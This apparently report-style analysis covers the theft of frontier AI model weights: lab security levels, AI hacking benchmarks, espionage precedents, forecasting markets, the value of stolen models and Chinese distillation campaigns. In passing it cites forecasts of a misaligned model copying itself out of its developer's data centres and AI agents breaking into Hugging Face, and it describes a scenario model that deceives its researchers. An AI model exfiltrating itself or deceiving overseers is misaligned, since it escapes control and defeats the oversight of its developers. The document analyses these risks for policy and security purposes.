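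The two scales differ, however, and the companies might score lower on Dean's. He thought the threat from insiders had kept American companies at level 2, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard still does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders. A company that cannot stop a dishonest employee with access to the weights would not be at his level 3. But Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its systems, the step he expected to matter most. Nobody has published a grade for any company's protection of its secrets, so his 2.4 remains untested.

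At least one leading company tightened its security months earlier than Dean expected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a Financial Times report from July 2025, OpenAI was already keeping internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. It had also introduced biometric checks and let employees see only the projects they had clearance for. Yet the grade at the end of 2026 was no higher than Dean forecast, which suggests that level 3 is harder to reach than he thought.

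Dean's forecast for China looks less accurate. Moonshot AI and several other Chinese developers still publish the weights of strong models, so they have no need to protect those weights. China's visible industry does not look like the one Dean described, although the country could be running a closed national project in secret. Chinese companies may also have become stricter with their staff earlier than he predicted. Dean expected China to keep few secrets until 2027, but The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek's employees had to hand in their passports.

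His figures for 2027 are much bolder, with the leading company rising 1.7 levels in a single year. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most laboratories were then between SL2 and SL3. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. If Ladish and the Financial Times are both right, the companies rose by at most one level in almost three years. Dean expects government money and AI labour to make the next two levels much quicker to reach, but Ladish cites RAND's view that the research needed for SL5 alone might take five years.

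The theft itself is due in early 2027, so nobody can score it yet.

### AI systems as hackers

Dean also forecast how good AI systems would become at hacking. He used a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a team of five leading professionals would need. He put the horizon at 50 minutes for December 2025, 5 hours for December 2026, 24 hours for April 2027 and 200,000 hours by the end of 2027.

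Dean based the early figures on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The hardest problem took the fastest human team 25 hours. He assumed that real hacking tasks take about five times as long, partly because competition problems always have a solution and a hacker often has to try several approaches. An AI that solved all of Cybench would therefore have a horizon of 5 hours.

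His numbers imply that the horizon would double about every 4.6 months during 2026. Similarly, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models it assessed, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

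AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in six of ten attempts, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

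In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in all 23 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

This is hard to convert into Dean's unit, because the 15 hours are the model's time, not a human team's. But five people working for five hours do only 25 hours of work, and experts would probably need longer than that to get through a network that AISI had expected to hold for the rest of the year. If so, AI hacking ability was already ahead of Dean's forecast in December 2026, while laboratory security was level with the forecast or slightly behind it.

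The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were off, one standard Windows protection did not work in the simulation, and no security team was watching. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start, though they still had no passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test measured.

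To steal weights, a thief must take control of a network and also get several terabytes of data past an alert defender. The models in AISI's test did not have to complete the second step, which is the one laboratories guard most closely.

AI that is better at hacking still makes theft more likely, because it makes attacks cheaper. Ladish says that advanced states can already get into almost any target but have to choose their targets carefully. They rely on flaws that the software's makers don't know about, each of which costs millions of dollars to find and may be revealed when used. If AI finds such flaws cheaply, a state can afford to attack more laboratories more often.

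AI may help weaker attackers even more. When RAND (2024) announced its study, it said, for example, that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, and the most capable state more than an 80 per cent chance. RAND assigns its weakest class of attacker a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for five typical Zero Energy runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. For now, the safeguards on the public version hinder such attacks. But Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking ability, so people may be able to download an equally skilled model and remove its safeguards around the middle of 2027.

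Defenders have the same tools as attackers, and Dean expects the advantage to shift to defenders starting in 2028. Until then, a laboratory that leaves its security unchanged will become easier to steal from each month. Staying at SL3 will require constant improvement, because the criminals that SL3 is meant to stop are also getting better.

### What earlier espionage implies

Dean bases his figure for spies on the Manhattan Project, where he counts roughly five among the thousand most important employees, or 0.5 per cent. He assumes the same rate at the leading American laboratory in December 2024 and expects it to reach 1 per cent by December 2026. If each employee independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one is 1 − 0.995^*n*.

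That chance is more than 99 per cent for a thousand people, 63 per cent for 200 and 39 per cent for 100. To bring it below 10 per cent, a laboratory would have to limit access to 21 people, which is close to the low tens that some of RAND's experts insisted on. The people Dean polled in January 2025 were a little more hopeful. They gave a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even with careful selection, and a 32 per cent chance for a Chinese project.

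However, the Manhattan Project is a single case, and its known spies are only those who were eventually identified, so the real rate may have been higher. An AI laboratory also hires and vets people differently from a wartime weapons project. A spy who can pass on ideas may have no way of copying the weights, so the calculation is better evidence about the theft of secrets than about the theft of models.

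The F-35 fighter is a better comparison for a company with many suppliers. The design work alone cost more than $50 billion, and the American government badly wanted to protect it. Ladish says China still obtained many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from them to others. AI laboratories similarly depend on cloud providers and data contractors. A stolen model would also be useful sooner than stolen aircraft plans, since the aircraft would still have to be built.

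Employees can be the weak point even at companies with a good reputation for security. In 2024, Google engineer Linwei Ding was accused of stealing AI chip secrets for a Chinese start-up, according to Ferra.ru's *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ*. Thiergart describes what seems to be the same case and says the engineer left with more than 500 documents. This supports Dean's view that design knowledge leaks more easily than weights, because documents are small and engineers need them for their work.

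Attackers without a state behind them have also succeeded. In 2022 a loosely organised group called Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips. Ladish says the group got in by tricking people and needed no advanced tools. SL3 is meant to stop groups like this.

These cases show that a determined state can steal from a well-funded organisation that knows it is a target, but not how often such attempts succeed. People remember the famous thefts and seldom hear about failures, and secrecy hides successes too. Ladish points out that most names on leaked target lists from America's National Security Agency never appeared in public reports of attacks. In 2024 he already expected that a state had stolen model weights. He knows the field well, but he offered no direct evidence, and nobody has confirmed such a theft since.

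### Public forecasting questions

Forecasting sites also carry questions about theft. Few people have answered most of them, and the latest values available are several months old.

On 9 May 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, gave a 41 per cent chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2027 that a cyberattack had compromised a model's weights. Only 36 people had traded. An automated trader that estimated the chance at 18 per cent moved the market's probability by almost four percentage points with one small bet.

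The May price of 41 per cent was probably too high. Dean's participants put the chance that Washington would learn of a theft within a month at 47 per cent. If companies announced every theft that Washington learned of that quickly, and no others, a 41 per cent chance of an announcement would imply an 87 per cent chance of a theft in less than eight months. The chance of an announcement should also be lower now because the deadline is close. If the risk were the same every day and no theft had been announced, the 41 per cent chance in May would have fallen to about 6 per cent by 4 December.

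On 9 September 2026, fourteen forecasters on Metaculus, which scores people on their accuracy, gave a 7 per cent chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that the AI agents which broke into Hugging Face in July had also taken OpenAI's weights. Dean had put the chance of an AI copying itself out of its developer's data centres at below 1 per cent in December 2026, rising to 30 per cent a year later.

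In May 2022, Metaculus asked whether the weights of one model with 175 billion parameters would become public through a leak or hack before 2023. The 57 forecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and it did not happen. But the weights of one of Meta's language models leaked in 2023, shortly after the question closed. A low probability for one model over eight months is compatible with a much higher probability for the whole industry over several years.

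In December 2024, Metaculus asked whether anyone would steal or leak the weights of any frontier laboratory's model before 2030. The forecast stood at 57 per cent, and participants expected the typical answer to be 65 per cent. Only six people took part. Leaks and thefts by anyone count, so the question is easier to satisfy than the statement in Dean's poll about theft by a state.

In December 2025, the only three traders in a Manifold market put the chance that a Russian group will steal such weights before 2030 at 50 per cent. For the market to resolve yes, a government must publicly name the Russians, or the victim or a security firm must do so with backing from a major news outlet. A detailed press investigation could also count. A theft that nobody discovered would resolve as no.

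## What a thief would gain

Most of these forecasting questions count any theft of a frontier model's weights, but the consequences depend on who the thief is. A government with large data centres could use a stolen model for AI research, while a criminal gang might find a free model almost as useful.

### Who would steal a model, and why

Banerjee lists seven possible motives, though he thinks the first two are weak. A thief might want to sell access to the model to the public, or to learn how the laboratory built it. Other thieves might want to obtain a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests, sell the weights to a government, or use a model before its release. An activist might publish the weights on principle. The thief might also be the model itself, if it is misaligned and copies itself to computers that its developer does not monitor.

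A state with its own AI programme would gain most, especially from an unreleased model that speeds up research. A state without one would gain less, as in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), where Russian spies routinely take methods from American companies but Russia has no notable project to use them in.

Any state could still use a stolen model for surveillance or hacking, which needs far fewer chips than research does. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Stealing the model before its release would have given China much the same opportunity. Anthropic adds that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than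 in all of 2025. A thief could have exploited flaws like these until they were fixed.

A rival company could adapt a stolen model quickly, and could use it to write code, produce training data and run experiments. But it has little reason to steal a model that the laboratory has released, because it can already buy access. Stealing a model would also risk lawsuits, prosecution and employees reporting the theft. Selling access to the stolen model would be riskier still. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious product. A company that used the stolen model only internally would avoid this test.

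Selling access to a stolen model would probably not be profitable. Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief, although he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy would slow its response.

A criminal group could rent enough chips to run one copy of the model for fraud or hacking. It might earn more by selling the weights, since Banerjee thinks some governments might pay more than $100 million. RAND puts the budget of a criminal operation at $1 million or less, so even a much lower price would leave a large profit. But a leading state can run its own OC4 operation for $10 million or less, and would pay more than that only if it could not steal the weights itself. Banerjee also assumes that only countries trying to build AGI would buy, so there would be few buyers.

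### Choosing when to steal

A thief may get only one chance, because a laboratory that discovers a theft will tighten its security. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders therefore have to decide whether to steal the model Agent-1 now or wait for a better one, at the risk that security will be too tight by then.

The scenario's figures give a thief a reason to wait for a better model. Early in 2026, having Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent. A year later, Agent-2 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress three times as fast, an increase of 200 per cent. If a thief could get the same benefits and expected only one successful theft, it would gain more by waiting as long as its chance of still getting in a year later was above one in four. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves out the year in which the thief could have been using Agent-1.

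Some capable states may therefore already have a way into a laboratory and be saving it for a more valuable model. If so, a lack of thefts so far would be weak evidence about the next few years. Banerjee is less sure that the thief has only one chance, and would not be surprised if attackers had many, because security is hard.

Exposure also harms a state diplomatically. A state that uses a stolen model quietly can deny the theft, but denial becomes harder as more companies and agencies use the model. The need for secrecy therefore limits how much a stolen model can benefit the state's economy.

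### How far ahead the stolen model would be

Open-weight models lag the frontier by an average of four months, which limits the value of theft. That lag amounts to 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's comparison gave a lag of three months, so open-weight models do not seem to be catching up.

Suppose a thief copies a model on the day of its release and needs six weeks to get it working. If open-weight models lag four months behind, the thief can use the model for two and a half months before a free one is equally good. If the thief copies it six months before its planned release, that period grows to eight and a half months. A thief interested mainly in hacking would have longer in both cases, because open-weight models are further behind at hacking.

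China's position also depends on its closed models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A successful theft could close the gap completely for a while.

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces the 2.7 per cent figure to Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464.

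The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Voters asking everyday questions may hardly notice a difference that matters a great deal in research or hacking, so Epoch AI's index is the better guide to what a state would gain from theft.

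### Whether the thief has enough chips

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This ratio of about seven to one is close to the one Heim used when he argued that compute matters more than having an equally good model.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. A spy agency might hesitate to put stolen American weights on rented foreign servers, where somebody could find them.

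China has more than enough chips to run a stolen model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. If a stolen model needed 64 chips, the number Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3, this site alone could run more than 1,200 copies, each serving many users. This estimate is rough because chips differ in memory as well as speed. Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre.

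The tighter limit is compute for experiments. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its research model and 25 per cent for experiments. A thief with a seventh of OpenBrain's compute could run plenty of copies, but their experiments would take longer.

A compute advantage can be converted roughly into months of lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. Heffernan cites an IFP estimate that 16 times the training compute would give a lead of about 13 months, which would shrink to 6.5 months once distillation has helped the follower. If the lead grows by the same amount each time the compute ratio doubles, the 13-month figure implies a lead of about 11 months for ten times the compute, slightly below Astral Codex Ten's range.

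China is unlikely to close the compute gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory that year.

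American policy could shrink the US compute advantage faster than Chinese factories could. In 2025, the Trump administration considered allowing sales of more advanced chips to China. According to IFP figures cited by Astral Codex Ten, such sales would have reduced the advantage from 10–30x to about 2x. A stolen model would then have been much more useful to China, which could have run far more experiments with it.

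### How long a lead takes to recover

The following illustration combines these factors, using invented numbers. It measures the lead in months of the leader's progress, so the leader advances one month per month. The follower advances *s* months per month, and *s* is less than 1 because the follower has fewer chips. A theft cuts the lead from *L* to *d*. Some lead remains because the leader keeps improving its models while the thief gets the stolen one working. The gap then grows by 1 − *s* each month, so the lead returns to its old length after:

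(*L* − *d*) / (1 − *s*) months

If a theft cuts the leader's lead from 6 months to 1.5 and the follower then advances at 0.7 times the leader's pace, the leader needs 15 months to regain its original lead. If the stolen model also speeds up the follower's research to 0.9 times the leader's pace, that takes 45 months. If the follower matches or exceeds the leader's pace, the leader never regains its original lead.

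The thief gains 4.5 months in both cases, but the effect lasts three times as long when the stolen model also speeds up research. Losing a model that can do research is therefore much more serious than losing one that is only good at answering questions, even if both are equally far ahead of the thief's own model.

The 45-month estimate assumes that the stolen model stays equally useful, which is unlikely because it ages. If the model raises the follower's rate to 0.9 for one year and the rate then returns to 0.7, the lead is 2.7 months at the end of that year. The lead then takes another 11 months to reach 6 months, so the whole recovery takes 23 months.

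Rebuilding the 6-month lead also doesn't undo the loss. If the follower moves at 0.7 times the leader's speed, the lead would have grown to 10.5 months in the same time without the theft, so it stays 4.5 months shorter than it would have been.

Repeated theft can keep the lead from fully recovering. If the follower advances at 0.7 times the leader's speed and steals the newest model every twelve months, the first theft cuts the lead by 4.5 months and each later one by 3.6, so the lead then moves between 1.5 and 5.1 months. At 0.9 times the leader's speed, the lead never exceeds 2.7 months after the first theft, and each later theft cuts it by only 1.2. A thief that is close behind therefore has less reason to risk exposure by stealing again.

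Imperfect security helps even if it only makes thefts less frequent. If the follower progresses at 0.7 times the leader's pace, the lead averages 3.3 months when a theft happens every year and 5.1 months when one happens every two years.

If AI research is automated, the lead may compound, because a better model helps to build the next one. Suppose the lead doubles every six months and a theft cuts it from 6 months to 1.5. It then takes two doublings, or 12 months, to return to 6. That is quicker than the 15 months in the first example, but without the theft the lead would have reached 24 months by then. The lead is therefore 18 months shorter than it would have been, and the difference keeps growing.

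| | Lead grows steadily | Lead doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Time to return to a 6-month lead | 15 months | 12 months |
| Lead at that time without a theft | 10.5 months | 24 months |
| Loss at that time | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Later loss | Stays at 4.5 months | Keeps growing |

The compounding case assumes that the leader's better model and larger supply of chips keep increasing its advantage. Anthropic expects something similar, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. But the compounding could stop early if new ideas became harder to find. *AI 2027* assumes that even very fast automated research eventually reaches such limits. A thief with as many chips as the leader could also use the stolen model to overtake it.

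### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a hypothetical theft and its consequences. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps for its own research. China steals the model's weights in February. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, but it cannot get the model back.

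By August, China is two months behind. DeepCent has retrained the stolen model and uses it for research, but progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. Its AI systems make algorithmic progress 10 times as fast as people could alone, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain.

Two months is a large gap at that speed. OpenBrain reached a multiplier of 10 in June, and between June and August it makes 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A thief only two months behind can therefore be using methods that are years out of date.

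Under the recovery formula, OpenBrain would need eight months to extend a two-month lead to six months if the follower moves at half its speed. That takes it to April 2028. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so the lead would not recover in time for the most important decisions.

After the theft, the White House puts OpenBrain "on a shorter leash" and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little serious damage because China has isolated its main data centre. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain's defence contract soon requires security clearances. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreign employees and some people who worry about AI safety, fearing that the latter might become whistleblowers.

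The theft thus gives the model to one more country and leaves fewer people inside OpenBrain who might object to how the company uses its own copy. Officials later make contingency plans to take other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent.

The short lead also makes OpenBrain less willing to slow down. When its researchers find frightening but inconclusive evidence that their newest model is deceiving them, the company must decide whether to go back to a less capable one. In *AI 2027*, one reason to continue is that China is only a few months behind. The people deciding would also lose power if they slowed down. The theft adds to the case for continuing but doesn't settle the decision, since OpenBrain continues in one of the scenario's two endings and slows down in the other.

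Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast much less certain after 2026 and think progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they describe. If it were five times slower, the four months between August and December would become twenty, and OpenBrain would regain its six-month lead well before superintelligence.

### Three effects on timelines

Theft can affect the pace of AI development in three ways. A follower that steals the leader's model reaches a given capability sooner. The leader may also hurry, which brings forward the date when anyone first reaches that capability. And the leader has less time to be careful before the follower catches up.

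The same illustration shows how these effects differ. Suppose the leader is twelve months from a dangerous capability, and the follower is six months behind with a normal rate of 0.7. A theft then cuts the gap to 1.5 months.

| Case | Leader gets there after | Follower gets there after | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 12 months | 25.7 months | 13.7 months |
| Theft, with the follower's rate still 0.7 | 12 months | 19.3 months | 7.3 months |
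| Theft that raises the follower's rate to 0.9 | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| The same theft, and the leader works 20 per cent faster | 10 months | 15 months | 5 months |

In the second and third cases, theft does not change when the capability first exists, but the follower gets it sooner, which leaves the leader less time to test its system or negotiate. The capability first exists earlier only in the last case, because the leader responds to the theft by hurrying. This gives the leader two more months before the follower gets the capability, but if the leader saves time by skipping tests, it will be less prepared when it reaches the dangerous capability.

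A theft could also delay the leader if the government responded with strict security, so it could make the first arrival either earlier or later. The other two effects are easier to predict, since they require only that the thief can use what it has stolen.

Epoch AI names three ways companies with little compute can keep up: developing better methods and data faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' innovations, or using the leaders' models. A company that already does all three well has less to gain from stealing a leader's weights, and the theft would speed up its progress less.

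### Discoveries that are worth more than the lead

All these calculations treat capability as a single quantity measured in months. But a laboratory may hold one discovery that gives a thief far more than a few months of general progress.

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's sensitive communications, urged agencies to strengthen their encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption systems in current use. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a different, highly theoretical finding about newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. An official distinguished the two discoveries but would not name the companies that had reported the weaknesses to the government.

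The NSA called the weaknesses, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the statements concern different questions. Well-implemented encryption may be safe today, but spies are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

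A thief who learned how to exploit such a weakness might not need the model that found it or the leader's supply of chips. The method could fit in a short document, so limits on outgoing data would do little to protect it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that any code-breaking methods the laboratories discover may be vulnerable to theft. An intelligence service with years of stored messages could gain more from one such method than from a model that is slightly better at everything.

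The open-weight lag is a poor guide to the value of a discovery like this. A laboratory one month ahead in general capability might find something that nobody else finds for years, or something that its competitors find the following week. The NSA referred to companies in the plural, so more than one may have found a weakness, in which case exclusive knowledge may not last long.

The public evidence doesn't show how serious these weaknesses are or how much computing power an attacker would need to exploit them. Joseph Hall of Quantum Secure Encryption, a company that sells such protection, said the government was not claiming that encryption was already broken. The case illustrates the kind of secret a laboratory can hold, but it is weaker evidence of how valuable this one is.

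A laboratory can make such a secret less worth stealing by reporting the weakness, as these companies did, so that others can repair it. The repair does not protect messages that spies have already copied, which they can still decrypt if they obtain the method. A laboratory also has no similar way to make a model less worth stealing when the model is valuable for its general ability.

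## What leaks without the weights being stolen

A laboratory can lose something valuable, such as a code-breaking method, without losing its model weights. Rivals can also query a model and train on its answers, hire the people who built it, or read what its developer publishes. If these routes give a rival most of what stealing the weights would, protecting the weights achieves much less.

### How distillation works

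A language model usually starts by learning to imitate text from the internet. In distillation, it learns to imitate another model's answers, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains. The leading companies have no better model to copy, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. American companies now spend more than half their compute on this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that distils the finished model gets the successful answers without spending compute on the failed attempts.

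A follower can also use the stronger model to write tasks for its own reinforcement learning or to grade its model's attempts. This takes more compute than imitation, because the follower's model still has to generate those attempts.

Distillation works best for particular skills that a developer can demonstrate many times, such as mathematics and coding. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, though it still got more than half the questions wrong. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which relays a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

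The follower also needs to start with a strong model. The answers cover only the questions asked, so the model must already know enough to apply what it learns to other questions. Training such a model takes many chips, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too. Export controls therefore still hinder a company that distils.

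A rival cannot distil a model that it cannot query. Anthropic's Model 2 is therefore protected from distillation as long as only the company's staff can use it, although outsiders did briefly gain access to Mythos Preview through a contractor.

### What the laboratories disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had obtained access through resellers.

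| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision | The data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
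| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | The data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a number that a busy ordinary customer could also reach. Limiting each customer's use would therefore have done little to stop the campaigns. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

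DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but its 150,000 exchanges were only about 1 per cent of the total and fewer than a fifth of the number of examples in its own small-model experiment. It may have taken more from other companies. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. According to Lawfare, Google also reported in February a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

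Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. So a follower can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it is released.

Hindustan Times reports that by September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese companies had collected in five months. That is more than ten times the February figure, if a message is about the same as an exchange. But Anthropic did not say what period the February figure covered, and it may have become better at detecting such campaigns.

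### The September advisory

In April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took up the complaint in a memo. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made more detailed accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. The agencies also think the Chinese government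 probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 was out by 24 July, so Moonshot had less than two months to use the data. In that time, Moonshot could have taught K3 particular skills, but it could hardly have trained such a large model from scratch.

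The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. That cannot be right as written, because DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes a version of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so a model's presence on the list is not always evidence of unauthorised access.

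The best-supported accusation is that people at some of these companies used accounts that hid their identity to question American models on a very large scale. Anthropic explained how it identified them but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust what it says. There is less evidence about what the companies did with the answers, and less still about how much their models improved. Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times notes, but they could have learned to do so from chatbot answers posted online.

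### What the accused answered

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed published its report in February. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's account of the advisory in September.

The Chinese government has replied several times. Its embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 9 September, the Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms. It did not mention fraudulent accounts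 but called the regional restrictions in American user agreements unfair.

Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. The Straits Times reports that at meetings in July, they told American counterparts they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that Chinese companies are not the only ones that do this. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, while Anthropic's terms forbid what it says the three companies did.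 Distillation itself is not illegal, so the dispute is mainly about how the companies got access and whether breaking a seller's terms amounts to theft.

### How much of China's progress it explains

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months, so by Khan's estimate it could grow to nearly six to twelve. Heffernan cites a similar estimate from IFP, that distillation halves the leader's advantage. Nobody has measured the effect directly, because nobody has seen how the same companies would have done without distilling.

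There is a reasonable case that such leakage matters less. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, although many of them work abroad. Chinese companies also have to train their own base models before distillation can help much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better algorithms, though they count distillation from reasoning models as one of those improvements.

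The argument over DeepSeek's training costs doesn't show how much the company copied. The American agencies call its published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, and outside analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million figure therefore never showed that DeepSeek could build a frontier model cheaply.

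Chinese companies must be making up for their shortage of chips in other ways, since individual American technology giants have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list kinds of American help other than distillation, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and researchers who return home. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and American companies could act against it.

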